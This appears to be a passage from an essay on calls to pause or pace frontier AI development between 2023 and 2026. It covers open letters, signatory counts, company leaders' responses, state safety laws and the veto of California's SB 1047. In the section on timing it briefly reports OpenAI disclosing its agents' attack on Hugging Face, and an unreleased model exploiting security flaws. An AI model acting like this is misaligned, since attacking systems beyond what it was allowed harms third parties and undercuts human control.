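Many experts already accepted conditional restraint in 2023. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI companies to stop work together when tests reveal danger, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That year's open letter called for an immediate pause, and its opponents often objected that nothing yet justified one.

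In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it was safe. More than 800 prominent people signed on the first day, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

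On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. A copy of the list of signatories by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows 1,134 names that day, and the number soon passed 1,200. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

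This is strong evidence against the fear that asking to slow AI would necessarily turn its developers against the people asking. Still, the letter's wording strongly affected who signed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised it for asking only that governments prepare the means to slow AI, for avoiding the words "pause" and "slowdown", and for leaving out the full scale of the danger. Someone who thought AI was moving at the right speed could still sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, but a CNN report on 6abc was headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

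The signatories' own comments, which Mowshowitz collected, differ widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who goes by viemccoy did not favour stopping, and promised to fight to ensure that any pause ended. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and did not have to hold this group together, criticised the letter for "softpedaling". Yudkowsky's side therefore remained outside this consensus, even if it no longer had to explain why anyone would want to slow down.

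Mowshowitz quotes estimates, based on signature counts and LinkedIn's staff figures, that put the share of employees who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The staff figures include many people who don't build AI, and people who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed. Nearly half the names came from Anthropic, whose founders have stressed safety from the start. Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, almost a quarter (267) withheld their names, so some employees may have thought that asking for restraint could still hurt their careers.

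The timing matters most for any comparison with the 2000s. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost twenty years. In June the company called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the employees' letter appeared a week later. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and Axios reported that he had called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally". In 2005 nobody could have pointed to an incident of this kind, and none of the companies whose staff signed in 2026 was building anything that might cause one. The letter is therefore evidence of how developers respond to a call for restraint after a scare, but not of how they would have responded to the same call twenty years earlier.

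In September, Amodei went further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace AI and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

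President Trump was much less receptive. He said that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Byrnes had expected developers to resent people who asked the government to slow AI, but by the autumn of 2026 several leading developers were asking for help to do so.

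### What governments did with the majority's wishes

Governments began discussing the dangers of AI before they acted on calls for restraint. In March 2023 the British government published plans that promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", which ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported alongside news of the letter. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of whether AI threatened humanity had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated but accepted that no one could rule out a catastrophe. These concerns received a more respectful hearing than they had in the 2000s, but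 none of these responses slowed AI development.

American states have gone further than the federal government. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's law is similar. Following such laws can take a company some time and money, and an embarrassing report might make it more careful. But a developer that complies can still train its next model as large and as soon as it likes.

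The laws' sponsors seem to agree that the laws cannot slow AI development, since they have asked the companies to do it. On 3 September 2026 Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The five legislators had led the passage of laws in New York, Illinois and California that they describe as the country's three strongest. They also wanted governments to act, but wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could, and that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe.

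Policy fell short of what the public told pollsters it wanted. Majorities said AI was moving too fast, and 65% of voters in AIPI's 2023 polling wanted developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, but they got disclosure requirements instead. One reason is that voters rank AI low among their concerns, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that elites and institutions decide policy on such subjects. Another is organised lobbying by the industry. A slowdown would also have large costs that politicians can easily see. Axios estimated in July 2026 that about 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI and that those shares held a record third of American wealth, and officials feared that a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China.

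In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely, much like the "off switch" that 86% of voters supported in a 2026 AIPI poll. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that legislators would be drawn to such safeguards because they sound strict, and he was right about that. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. The law he signed a year later did not include the shutdown requirement.
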